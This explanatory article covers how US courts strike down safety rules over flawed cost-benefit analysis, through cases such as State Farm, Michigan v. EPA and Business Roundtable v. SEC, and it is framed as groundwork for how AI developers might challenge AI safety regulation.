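# Economic-analysis requirements as grounds for striking down safety rules, and what they mean for AI

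## How a US safety rule is made and how a court can set it aside

In the United States, federal agencies write most of the detailed safety rules that bind companies, covering things like car equipment and the length of window-blind cords. Congress and successive presidents have told many of these agencies to assess a rule's costs, benefits or market effects before issuing it. These duties are economic-analysis requirements, and agencies usually meet them with a cost-benefit analysis, which estimates, in money where possible, what a rule costs and what harm it prevents. A company that objects to a rule can sue, and a federal court may cancel the rule if the agency did the analysis badly, even if the judges accept that the product is dangerous.

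A regulator must therefore give reasons before it restricts a firm, but a private firm usually does not have to give reasons before it sells a product. As a result, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may be able to use economic-analysis requirements to challenge safety rules more easily than the public could use any comparable duty to challenge the release of an AI system. Whether they can depends on ordinary administrative law, much of which courts developed in disputes over cars, power plants and household goods.

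### From statute to judgment

An agency can make a rule only if Congress has passed a statute giving it the power to do so. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default procedure for making rules and challenging them in court.

The rule on window blind cords is a good example because the whole process took less than two years. In 1972 Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission and gave it authority to set safety standards for consumer products. Small children can strangle themselves on blind cords, and the Commission counted at least 209 deaths and near misses among children aged eight and under between 2009 and 2021. Judge Pan (2023) recounts in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* that the industry had kept a voluntary safety standard since 1996. The 2018 version eliminated hazardous cords on ready-made "stock"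 blinds, but not on "custom" blinds, which are made to a buyer's measurements and account for 44% of units sold.

On January 7, 2022, the Commission published its proposal to close that gap. Section 553 of the APA, which the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* reproduces, requires an agency to announce the terms or substance of a proposed rule and the legal authority for it. Anyone interested may then send in data, views or arguments. The Commission received 2,060 written comments and held a hearing in March.

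After considering the comments, an agency that decides to go ahead publishes a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The APA requires only a "concise general statement", but agencies know that judges will read it closely. The Commission's statement filled about fifty pages of the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The Commission approved the final rule unanimously and published it on November 28, 2022. Custom blinds would have to be cordless, keep their cords out of reach or have cords no longer than eight inches. Manufacturers had 180 days to comply.

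Firms normally cannot sue over a proposed rule. The U.S. Code lets courts review "final agency action" and any other action that a particular statute makes reviewable. Once the blind rule was final, the manufacturers' trade association filed a petition for review with the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal rules. It also asked for a stay, an order that suspends a rule while the case is pending. The court granted the stay before the compliance date, so no one ever had to comply with the rule.

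On September 12, 2023, the court agreed that corded blinds pose a deadly risk to children and that the industry's voluntary standard did not address it adequately, but it still canceled the rule. It did so because the Commission had not published the incident reports behind its injury count, had used the wrong prices to estimate costs, and had kept the 180-day deadline based on one manufacturer's statement, even though 401 commenters and its own staff disagreed.

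### Arbitrary-and-capricious review

The APA tells courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the leading account of those words comes from a dispute over car safety. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in either airbags or automatic seatbelts. In 1981, under a new president, its safety agency dropped the requirement. By then manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, but most of the belts would be easy to detach permanently, and the agency doubted that the safety gain would justify a cost of about $1 billion. Insurers sued. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote for the Supreme Court that judges may not substitute their judgment for the agency's, but that the agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between its findings and its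 choice. An agency normally fails this test if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. The car-safety agency failed because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. Even if detachable belts were useless, that was a reason to stop accepting them as compliance, and it cast no doubt on airbags.

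The same test applies whether an agency tightens a rule or repeals it. White rejected the carmakers' argument that courts should look less closely at repeals. How closely courts should look in either case is harder to say, and the justices disagreed. All nine found the agency's silence on airbags indefensible, but they split five to four on seatbelts. Justice Rehnquist, in the partial dissent that Pierce (2026) revisits, found the agency's explanation on seatbelts adequate and thought a change of administration was a reasonable ground for reappraising a rule's costs and benefits.

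Some statutes, including the consumer product law, say instead that "substantial evidence" must support a rule. As Pan explains, the D.C. Circuit treats this as the same test under another name, while the Fifth Circuit read the consumer product law in 1978 as requiring more. This difference matters to a challenger who can choose between courts.

### Why only the agency's own reasons count

A court reviewing a rule works from the rulemaking record, which contains the data, studies, comments and explanations that must support the rule. It hears no witnesses and gathers no new evidence. In *State Farm*, the lawyers defending the repeal argued that airbags were difficult to fit in small cars and might provoke a public backlash, among other objections to requiring them. Justice White refused to consider these arguments, however good they may have been, because the agency had not given them when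 it made its decision.

Congress entrusted the choice to the agency. If a court accepted reasons that lawyers thought of later, or supplied its own, someone else would in effect be making the policy. Public comment would also lose much of its value, since people can only rebut reasoning and data they have seen. The court decided part of the blind case on that second ground. The Commission had released about a third of its incident reports, heavily redacted, in response to freedom-of-information requests. It produced a summary of the incidents only after the lawsuit began, which Pan held was too late. The manufacturers had to show only that they would have had something useful to say about the reports, not that seeing them would have changed the outcome. They had already asked, for instance, whether a spike in injuries in 2009 and 2010 came from one type of shade that the industry had since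 fixed.

An agency generally cannot make up for a weak analysis with a better one written during the lawsuit, or with evidence of harm that emerges after the rule is published. It has to reopen the rulemaking.

### Where the duty to weigh costs comes from

The most demanding economic-analysis requirements come from particular statutes. The consumer product law requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to prepare a cost-benefit analysis and to find that a rule's benefits "bear a reasonable relationship to its costs" and that the rule is the least burdensome way to prevent or reduce the injury. Courts enforce duties like these directly, as the D.C. Circuit did against the Securities and Exchange Commission in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011).

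To put the benefits of a safety rule into money, agencies use the value of a statistical life. This is the sum that expresses a small reduction in many people's risk of death, and it does not price any particular person. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and one of them, on average, would be spared. The value of a statistical life in this made-up case is $10 million:

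$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10,000,000

An agency multiplies the dollar value it assigns to preventing one death by the number of deaths it expects the rule to prevent, then adds the value of the injuries avoided. The Commission used this method to estimate the benefits of the window-blind rule at about $23 million.

The problem was the Commission's cost estimate. The Commission multiplied average prices for blinds by low and high estimates of the percentage by which manufacturing costs would rise. But the prices seem to have come from the online catalogs of two large retailers, which listed almost only stock products. Custom blinds cost more, in some cases as much as $5,000 each. The Commission's lawyers replied that the high estimate allowed for this. It could not have, because both estimates used the same prices, and both would have doubled if the true averages had been twice as high. However,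 the court rejected several other challenges to the analysis and noted that agencies must sometimes "hazard a guess" when they face serious uncertainty.

Even where no statute mentions costs, the APA may require an agency to consider them, since cost is usually an important aspect of the problem. In *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), Justice Kagan dissented from the result but agreed with the majority that an agency must take costs into account in some manner before it imposes significant burdens, unless Congress indicates otherwise. Courts can enforce this duty too, but it is less demanding than the consumer product law because an agency can satisfy it without a formal cost-benefit analysis.

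Presidents have added their own requirements. Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of any rule with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, reviews significant rules before publication. The president's staff enforce the order. A company cannot sue to enforce it, because the order states that it is not intended to create rights that a court could enforce against the government.

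An analysis that an agency prepares for the White House normally goes into the rulemaking record, and a serious flaw in a cost-benefit analysis can make the rule unreasonable under the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency's economists can also contradict its conclusion. In *State Farm*, the Court quoted the car-safety agency's own regulatory impact analysis, in which the agency had conceded that airbag technology was sound and effective.

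### Vacatur and what stays on sale

When a court finds a rule unlawful, its ordinary remedy is vacatur, an order that cancels the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) contrasts this with an injunction, which orders particular parties to do or stop doing something. Vacatur acts on the rule itself, so on the traditional view the agency can no longer enforce it against anyone, including firms that never sued. A challenger seeking vacatur only has to show that the rule was unlawful, while one seeking an injunction must also show that no other remedy would cure the harm and that the order serves the public interest.

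Sometimes a court sends a rule back but leaves it in force while the agency repairs its reasoning. Lawyers call this remand without vacatur. Judges considering it commonly ask how serious the error is and how much disruption canceling the rule would cause. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the practice, and lower courts treat it as an exception. For a safety rule, the choice between canceling it and leaving it in force can matter as much as the finding of error, because it determines whether the rule protects people in the meantime.

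The traditional view of vacatur is now in dispute. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court curbed injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit, but it left open whether the APA lets courts vacate agency action, in a footnote quoted by the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment. On October 14, 2026, the government petitioned the justices to decide that question in a case about surprise medical bills, according to the Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026). The government wants courts to block a rule only for those who sued. Raw Story's *Trump's new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026) reports the view of Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, that unlawful rules would then take longer to remove.

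A government victory would probably hurt industry less than it would hurt the public. A trade association could still sue on behalf of its members, and in a concentrated industry those members may make up most of the market. But if the people a rule is meant to protect persuade a court that it is too weak, an order confined to them may do nothing, because the agency does not regulate them. Justice Kavanaugh raised this problem in a 2024 concurrence, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and argued that courts must keep the power to vacate a rule in full.

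Vacatur normally restores the law as it stood before the rule. For most products, that law lets a firm sell without government approval. The best-known exception is new drugs, which need approval before sale. When the court vacated the blind rule, corded custom blinds therefore stayed on the market, subject only to the industry's voluntary standard. The 2018 version of that standard still allowed cords long enough to wrap around a child's neck, and a stricter revision was not due to take effect until June 2024. To try again, the Commission would have to return to the rulemaking with better data.

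When a court sets aside the repeal of a safety rule, the rule should come back into force. *State Farm* shows how slowly that can happen. In 1980 the car-safety agency estimated that automatic protection in every car would save 9,000 more lives a year. The insurers won in June 1983, and the Court sent the matter back to the agency. According to a later Justice Department brief, the new requirement began to phase in only in September 1986.

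Someone who wants a safety rule where none exists has weaker legal options. The APA lets any interested person petition an agency to issue one, and it lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". To sue, the petitioner must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. White also distinguished repealing a rule from never issuing one, and accepted that an agency may reasonably decline to adopt a safety standard if it is uncertain that the standard would work.

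## When a statute obliges the agency to weigh costs: Michigan v. EPA

Some safety statutes require an agency to weigh costs, some permit it, and a few forbid it. The wording largely determines how a company can challenge a rule. A court can uphold a rule however expensive it is if Congress told the agency to disregard cost. But an agency that must weigh cost can lose in court over a rule that saves thousands of lives because it did the weighing at the wrong stage. Both have happened under the Clean Air Act, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers.

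### Costs barred, limited or permitted

A provision of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national limits on common pollutants such as soot and ozone, at levels "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), businesses argued that the EPA should also consider the cost of the limits. Justice Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that the text barred it from doing so. Congress had expressly mentioned cost in many other parts of the Act, and he would not read it into a provision about health. Industry can still challenge a limit on the ground that the science behind it is weak, but not on the ground that its benefits don't justify its cost.

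*American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981) was about cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis in textile workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires the Labor Department to choose the standard that best protects workers "to the extent feasible". Manufacturers wanted the department to show that the health gains were in reasonable proportion to the costs. Justice Brennan's majority opinion read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and held that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits, by putting workers' health above everything except the limits of what could be achieved. A standard that would cripple the industry was therefore not feasible, but if the industry could afford a standard, the department did not have to prove that the benefits justified the costs.

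The third case, *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), concerned the Clean Water Act. Power plants draw in river water for cooling and kill fish in the process, and the Act requires their intakes to use "the best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact". Riverkeeper, an environmental group, argued that those words did not allow the EPA to compare costs with benefits. The EPA had made that comparison and decided not to force existing plants to install closed-cycle cooling, the most protective system. Closed-cycle cooling would have cost about $3.5 billion a year, roughly nine times as much as the standards the agency chose. Scalia, again writing for the majority, held that the EPA could reasonably read the statute to allow the comparison, but did not hold that the agency had to make it.

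In each of these cases, the Court let the agency regulate, or decline to, on the terms it preferred. *Michigan v. EPA*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2015), draws a working rule from *Whitman*, *Entergy* and a similar 2014 case on cross-state pollution. An agency could not consider costs if the statute clearly put health first, but it could decide for itself whether to consider them if the statute was silent or ambiguous.

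### "Appropriate and necessary"

In 1990 Congress overhauled a Clean Air Act program for more than 180 hazardous air pollutants, including mercury. A factory or refinery is covered automatically if it emits more than 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of a combination. Congress treated fossil-fuel power plants differently because new acid rain controls might reduce their toxic emissions anyway. The EPA first had to study what danger would remain, and it could then regulate the plants only if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary".

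The EPA finished the study in 1998 and made the finding in 2000. In 2012 it reaffirmed the finding and issued emission limits in the same rule. It called regulation appropriate because the emissions endangered health and the environment and because controls were available. It called regulation necessary because the Act's other requirements had not removed the danger. According to the Supreme Court's *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the agency also said that costs "should not be considered" in deciding whether to regulate. It would consider them later, when it set the limits.

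The EPA published the rule with the cost-benefit analysis that Executive Order 12866 requires. The agency estimated that the rule would cost power plants $9.6 billion a year. It could put a money value on only part of the benefit from reducing hazardous pollutants, and that part came to between $4 million and $6 million a year. (Some online summaries mistakenly give this figure in billions.) The rule would also reduce fine particles and sulfur dioxide, which the hazardous-pollutant program does not cover. Including those reductions brought the estimated total benefit to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

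Twenty-three states and several industry groups sued, and on June 29, 2015, the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. Scalia wrote that "appropriate" is a broad term that naturally includes every relevant factor, and that agencies have long treated cost as a central one. He added that it would not even be rational to impose billions of dollars in costs for a few dollars in benefits. He distinguished his own opinion in *Whitman*, which excluded cost, because the statute there told the agency to protect public health rather than to do what is appropriate.

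Scalia took cost to mean any disadvantage, including harm to health. The government's lawyer had conceded at argument that the EPA would still call regulation appropriate if the control equipment harmed people more than the emissions did. Scalia also noted that Congress had told the EPA to examine both environmental effects and the cost of controls in a companion study of mercury. The agency had cited that study as proof that Congress cared about environmental effects, but it had not explained why the study's reference to costs was irrelevant.

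The majority required only that the EPA consider cost, above all the cost of compliance, before deciding whether to regulate. It did not require a formal analysis that put a money value on each advantage and disadvantage, and it let the agency decide, within reason, how to account for cost.

The rulemaking record already contained a favorable analysis, but the Court could not rely on it to uphold the rule because the EPA had said that the analysis "played no role" in its finding. The EPA would have had a much better case if it had added a paragraph citing its own numbers as an alternative basis for the finding.

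Justice Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that the rule would be unreasonable if the EPA had given cost no thought. Her answer was that the finding only opened the process, and that the agency had weighed costs at nearly every later step:

- The Act ties the minimum limits, called floors, to the average emissions of the best-performing 12% of plants in each category. Those plants had to make a profit, so Kagan reasoned that their emissions already reflected what was affordable.
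- The EPA grouped plants by fuel and technology, so that a plant burning low-grade coal did not have to match a very different one. It also let companies average emissions across units at one site.
- The agency could have gone beyond the floors, but it did so for only one kind of plant. For most of the others it decided that stricter limits would be unreasonable in view of their cost.

Scalia, writing for the majority, compared the EPA to someone who decides to buy a Ferrari without considering cost because he plans to consider it later, when choosing the sound system. Kagan, in dissent, compared the agency to a car owner who decides to replace worn brake pads before checking prices, knowing she has time to shop around.

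Which analogy fits depends on how much choice the EPA had left after its finding. The finding triggered the floors automatically, whatever they cost, which favors Scalia. Kagan reasonably replied that a limit some plants already meet is unlikely to be ruinous, although Scalia answered that the cleanest plants might be clean only because other laws had forced them to be. Her argument about timing is weaker. She wrote that the EPA could not have estimated costs before it had designed any limits, which was true in 2000, but when the agency reaffirmed the finding in 2012, it had both the limits and the $9.6 billion estimate.

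### Which benefits count

The judgment left open a question that mattered more to the value of the rule than anything it decided. The gains from fine particles and sulfur dioxide are indirect benefits, meaning benefits from reducing something other than the rule's target. (The opinions call them "ancillary".) Whether the mercury rule was a bargain or a colossal waste depends on whether they count:

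| Benefits counted | Benefits per year | Cost per year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous pollutants only, so far as the EPA could value them | $4–6 million | $9.6 billion | about −$9.6 billion |
| All pollutants | $37–90 billion | $9.6 billion | about +$27 billion to +$80 billion |

Costs are 1,600 to 2,400 times the benefits on the first line, while benefits are about four to nine times the costs on the second. Kagan listed the benefits included in the larger estimate, among them 4,200 to 11,000 fewer premature deaths and 4,700 fewer non-fatal heart attacks each year.

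The first line is so low partly because mercury's harms are hard to price. The EPA's dollar figure covered essentially one effect, the loss of IQ among children whose mothers had eaten freshwater fish caught by recreational anglers. It left out store-bought seafood and any effect on adults' hearts. Researchers have far better data linking fine particles to deaths, and the EPA uses the value of a statistical life to count each expected death as millions of dollars. A comparison that counts only direct benefits can therefore make a rule look worthless because the harm it targets is poorly studied.

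Opponents of counting indirect benefits rely mainly on the structure of the Act. Congress created a separate program for fine particles, with its own procedures and role for the states. If the EPA can justify a mercury rule by the fine particles it removes, the opponents argue, it can regulate those particles while avoiding the procedures. They argue that almost any rule for coal plants would also pass a cost-benefit test, whichever pollutant it targets. They also warn of double counting, since other rules might have removed some of the same particles anyway.

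Double counting is a measurement problem that an agency can address by modeling what other rules would achieve and crediting the new rule only with the remainder. The structural argument is harder to dismiss because it concerns what Congress authorized the agency to pursue. But it is hard to reconcile with the majority's own reasoning. Scalia insisted that harm to health from the control equipment would count against a rule, and such harm is an indirect effect. If the agency must count indirect harms to health, it is hard to see why it should ignore indirect benefits. The *Harvard Law Review* comment considered that imbalance a real possibility. Some justices had sounded skeptical of indirect benefits at argument, and a court that excluded them might still let challengers rely on indirect costs.

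### The mercury rule after the judgment

The judgment came too late to change much at the power plants. The first compliance deadline had passed more than two months earlier, in April 2015, and most companies had installed their controls, closed plants or obtained an extra year. The Supreme Court returned the case to the D.C. Circuit without cancelling the rule. In December 2015 the D.C. Circuit sent the rule back to EPA without vacating it, so the limits stayed in force.

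The EPA then reconsidered the question under three administrations and reached different results. In 2016 it compared the rule's cost with the power industry's revenues, its capital spending and the price of electricity, and found the cost reasonable. As a separate ground, it relied on the full cost-benefit analysis, including indirect benefits. In 2020 it withdrew the finding after weighing the billions in costs against $4 million to $6 million in direct benefits and refusing to give the indirect ones equal weight. But it left the emission limits in place, as much of the industry had asked. Utilities had already paid for the equipment, and some feared they would struggle to recover the money from customers if the law no longer required it. In 2023 the agency restored the finding after weighing all the benefits, including those it could not put a dollar value on. It also concluded that the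 original estimate had overstated the cost by billions of dollars a year.

In *Michigan*, the Court required the agency to consider cost in some way but let it choose the method, so each administration could use one that suited its conclusion, provided it explained the choice.

The next dispute was about stricter limits, which the agency adopted in May 2024, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Issues Rule to Limit Emissions of Hazardous Air Pollutants*. The amendments tightened the limit on particles that carry metals such as arsenic and lead, required continuous monitoring, and held plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, to the same mercury limit as other coal plants. Existing plants had until July 2027 to comply. In 2025 President Trump exempted nearly one-third of the country's coal-fired plants, according to Mealey's *EPA Repeals Air Emissions Rule; Suit Challenging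 Exemption Proclamation In Limbo* (2026). The EPA then repealed the amendments in February 2026, so no existing plant had to comply, and the 2012 limits remain. The repeal took effect on April 27, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

The Act requires the EPA to review its standards at least every eight years and revise them "as necessary" in light of new technology. Both the 2024 amendments and their repeal depended on what the agency considered necessary. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) shows how differently it weighed costs each time. In 2024 the EPA found the cost per pound of pollution removed high but reasonable, because the industry is large and rich and 93% of it already met the new particle limit. In 2026 it put the remaining cancer risk from the metals at no more than 0.3 in a million and reasoned that when the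 risk is that low, a new limit is necessary only if it is cheap, though it set no threshold for what counts as cheap.

The two analyses also counted different things. For 2028 to 2037, the 2024 analysis put compliance costs at $790 million, health benefits from fine particles and ozone at $260 million, and climate benefits at $130 million. Even with indirect benefits, the benefits given a dollar value were about half the costs, and the agency relied on benefits it could not price to make up the difference. The 2026 analysis reported $670 million in savings and put no dollar value on any harm to health, as part of a wider change in how the EPA values health benefits. It predicted that mercury emissions in 2030 would be 23% higher than under the 2024 rule.

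The EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), a fact sheet on the repeal, fairly responds that the 2024 analysis had not put a monetary value on the reductions in mercury, lead or arsenic either. It also credits the 2012 rule with "sharp reductions" in toxic emissions. By 2021, mercury emissions from coal plants were 90% below their level before the rule, although cheap natural gas also caused many coal plants to close in those years. The agency now cites the 2012 rule's success as proof that nothing stricter is needed, although it had withdrawn that rule's legal basis in 2020.

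Environmental groups have challenged the repeal in a court filing published by Earthjustice, an environmental law organization. Hart-Curran expects challengers to argue that the EPA never analyzed a limit between those of 2012 and 2024. The car-safety agency lost *State Farm* over a similar omission.

### Beyond power plants

*Michigan* can be read narrowly, as a ruling about one word in one provision, or broadly, as creating a presumption that reasonable regulation requires some attention to cost unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The *Harvard Law Review* comment argued that the majority's language supported the broad reading, and warned that courts might build the duty into arbitrary-and-capricious review itself. The dissent makes that more likely, because Kagan also accepted the general duty. All nine justices therefore endorsed a version of the presumption, though they disagreed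 about when the agency has to satisfy it.

In 2015 courts still deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and the EPA lost even under that lenient test. Justice Thomas wrote separately to question whether such deference was constitutional, and the Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves whether a statute that doesn't mention cost requires an agency to consider it.

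The most ambitious use of *Michigan* came within a year, in a case about financial regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The Council can designate a nonbank company for Federal Reserve supervision if the company's financial distress could threaten the country's financial stability. In December 2014 it designated MetLife, the insurer. The statute lists ten considerations for the Council to weigh, from the company's debts to its links with other firms, and adds "any other risk-related factors that the Council deems appropriate". It does not mention the cost of designation to the company, and the Council refused to consider that cost.

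In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington canceled the designation. She found that the Council had departed from its own guidance, without admitting it, by declining to assess how likely MetLife was to get into distress. She also found that the Council had assumed losses to other firms without estimating them. Citing *Michigan*, she held that the word "appropriate" required the Council to consider cost. She reasoned that cost was "risk-related" because heavy regulatory expenses could weaken the company.

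This goes some way beyond *Michigan*. In the Clean Air Act, "appropriate" described the whole decision to regulate. In the financial statute, it appears in the last item of a list, a catch-all for other risk-related factors the Council considers appropriate. Kagan's objection about timing also applies more strongly here, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the capital rules for designated insurers and the Council could not have known much about the cost. No appeals court ruled on the point, because the government dropped its appeal in 2018 after a change of administration. The decision does not bind other judges, but it remains the closest precedent for a company that an agency singles out as dangerous, and it would matter to any scheme for designating AI developers.

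Challenges based on *Michigan* have had less success under statutes that put health first. In 2024 the EPA lowered its annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter, outside its usual five-year cycle. States and industry groups sued. In November 2025 the agency, under new leadership, changed sides. The Justice Department's *Motion for Vacatur* asked the court to cancel the rule, arguing in part that the EPA had "unreasonably ignored costs" when it decided to review the limit early.

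The challengers tried to get around *Whitman*, which bars the EPA from considering costs when it chooses the level of a limit. The Act says that the agency shall revise its limits "as may be appropriate", and the challengers argued that *Michigan* therefore required it to consider costs when deciding whether to revise them at all. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument on June 26 in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Judge Ginsburg, who had also written the *Business Roundtable* decision against the Securities and Exchange Commission, reasoned that revisions must be appropriate "in accordance with" the provision on public health, so that provision's restrictions apply to the word "appropriate" too. Considering costs at either step would have the same forbidden effect. The court upheld the rule and refused the EPA's request to cancel it.

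If the request had succeeded, the EPA would have removed a health rule without the proposal, public comments and reasoned explanation that a repeal requires. The agency had earlier told the court that it planned a new rulemaking to replace the limit, but then called any such rulemaking "irrelevant". An administration that dislikes its predecessor's rule has a reason to agree with industry that the rule's economic analysis was defective.

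Twenty-five states have taken the argument to the Supreme Court, asking it in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* to confine *Whitman* to the choice of a limit in a regular five-year review. They also argue that if the EPA may not consider cost, nothing in the statute stops it from pursuing zero risk at any price, and that the Constitution bars Congress from handing over so large a choice without guidance. The Court rejected a similar claim in *Whitman* because "requisite" means no stricter than health requires. If the states win, a health-only statute would still protect the level of a limit from challenges based on cost, but companies could use cost to challenge the decision to revise it early.

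## How courts test an economic analysis: Business Roundtable v. SEC and its successors

The best-known example of a court rejecting an agency's economic analysis is *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), which concerned investor protection rather than physical safety. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had issued a rule that would have helped shareholders replace company directors, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down. The business groups that sued checked passages in the SEC's published explanation of the rule against one another. A company can use the same method against any rule that depends on forecasts.

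### The rule and the duty

Shareholders elect a company's directors, but few attend the annual meeting. Most vote by proxy, on a card that the board sends out and that lists only the board's nominees. A shareholder who wants to nominate someone else must send out separate materials and campaign for votes in a proxy contest, which can cost millions of dollars. Hayden and Bodie, in *The Bizarre Law and Economics of Business Roundtable v. SEC*, trace the idea of opening the company's card to shareholders' nominees back to an SEC staff proposal of 1942. In 2010 Congress expressly authorized the SEC to do this, and that August the commissioners adopted Rule 14a-11 by three votes to two.

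Under the rule, a shareholder or group that had held at least 3% of a company's voting power for three years could put nominees on the company's proxy card. The rule capped the number of nominees at one or a quarter of the board, whichever was greater, and barred anyone from using it to take control of a company.

The economic-analysis requirement came from a 1996 statute. When the SEC makes a rule in the public interest, it must consider, besides the protection of investors, whether the rule will promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation" (companies raising money to invest). The provision does not mention costs or require benefits to exceed them. According to Kraus and Raso, in *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the SEC opposed the provision as redundant because it had been publishing cost-benefit analyses voluntarily since the 1970s. Kraus, who had recently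 been a senior lawyer in the SEC's economics division, and Raso think that publishing them voluntarily was a mistake. As an independent agency, the SEC did not have to send its analyses to OIRA at the White House, so a court was often the first outside body with the power to reject them.

### Two earlier defeats

Before Business Roundtable in 2011, the SEC had already lost two cases over its duty to consider these effects. Eugene Scalia argued all three cases against the agency.

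*Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2005) concerned new conditions that the SEC imposed on mutual funds after a series of trading abuses. To make certain otherwise prohibited transactions, a fund needed an independent chair, and at least 75% of its directors had to be independent of the firm managing it. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who had run OIRA in the 1980s, wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the SEC had the power to impose these conditions and had given good reasons for them. He also held that the SEC did not have to commission a study of whether funds with independent chairs perform better, since an agency may sometimes rely on "informed conjecture".

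The SEC lost on costs. It had declined to estimate the cost of the 75% condition, because funds could comply in three different ways, or the cost of the extra staff an independent chair might hire. Ginsburg answered that the SEC might be able to give only a range for the first cost, but that it could have estimated the staff costs for a single fund without knowing how many funds would bear them. The agency still had to determine the economic effects "as best it can". It had also ignored a milder alternative that two of its five commissioners had suggested, requiring each fund to tell investors whether its chair was independent.

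The court returned the rule without canceling it. About a week later the SEC announced that it had considered the costs and that the rule needed no changes. The Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business lobby, sued again. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2006), the court held in April 2006 that the SEC should have taken public comment first. The court gave the SEC 90 days to reconsider, but the SEC never reissued the two conditions.

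The SEC next lost in *American Equity v. SEC* (2010), which involved fixed indexed annuities. These are savings products from insurers that guarantee most of the buyer's money and pay a return linked to a stock index. State insurance regulators oversaw them, but the SEC decided that they were also securities, which would have subjected them to federal disclosure and sales rules. The D.C. Circuit accepted that reading of the law but rejected the SEC's economic analysis. The SEC had said that its rule would increase competition by ending legal uncertainty. Chief Judge Sentelle pointed out that any decision would end the uncertainty, even a decision not to regulate. The SEC had also predicted that buyers would be better informed, but it had not checked how well state law already informed them. Its prediction therefore lacked a baseline, the economists' term for what would happen without the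 rule.

The SEC argued as a fallback that the statute had not required any analysis for this rule. The court refused to consider this argument because the agency had done the analysis without calling it optional. An agency that does an analysis voluntarily may therefore have to defend it.

In July 2009, the D.C. Circuit sent the annuity rule back for more work. An insurer asked the court to go further, and a year later it canceled the rule. The judges reasoned that cancellation would disrupt very little, because the rule had not yet taken effect and state law still applied. Companies therefore have good reason to sue early and ask for a stay, since a court can cancel a rule more easily before anyone relies on it.

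### The faults in the proxy rule

The SEC wrote far more about economics when it adopted the proxy rule. It predicted savings on printing and postage, better boards and higher share values. It acknowledged that companies would spend money opposing nominees and that managers might be distracted, and it concluded that the benefits justified the costs. On July 22, 2011, Ginsburg and two colleagues unanimously rejected almost every step of that reasoning.

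**How often shareholders would use the rule.** The SEC estimated that 269 companies a year would receive nominations when it proposed the rule. It cut the figure to 51 in the final version, partly because it had raised the required holding period from one year to three. The court found the lower figure reasonable but objected that the SEC had not used it consistently. The SEC said nominations would be rare when it discussed costs, but when it discussed savings on postage, it cited comments predicting that they would be common, including a survey in which about 15% of listed companies expected one.

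Suppose each contest costs a company $4 million and gains its shareholders $3 million, for a net loss of $1 million. An agency that assumes 269 contests when it adds up benefits but 51 when it adds up costs will report $807 million in benefits and $204 million in costs, so the rule will appear worthwhile even though every contest is a loss. The SEC could have avoided this inconsistency without new evidence by using 51 throughout.

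Ginsburg also wanted to know how many of the new nominations would replace traditional proxy contests. Without that figure, he wrote, the SEC could not tell whether the rule would produce enough contests to be worthwhile. This demand was harder to meet, because no one had data on a procedure that did not yet exist. It is also less convincing, because if contests have similar costs and benefits, their number affects the size of the gain or loss but not whether there is a gain. The number can change that only if some costs or benefits don't depend on how often shareholders use the rule.

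The SEC admitted that boards might spend heavily to defeat shareholders' nominees, but it neither estimated the spending nor claimed that it couldn't. It said the cost would be limited because directors' legal duties might stop them from spending company money on a fight, and because the 3% and three-year thresholds would keep nominations down. The court called the first point speculation. The SEC had no example of a board holding back, and a committee of the American Bar Association had told it that boards would feel bound to oppose a candidate they thought less suitable. The thresholds would reduce the number of contests without affecting the cost of each one.

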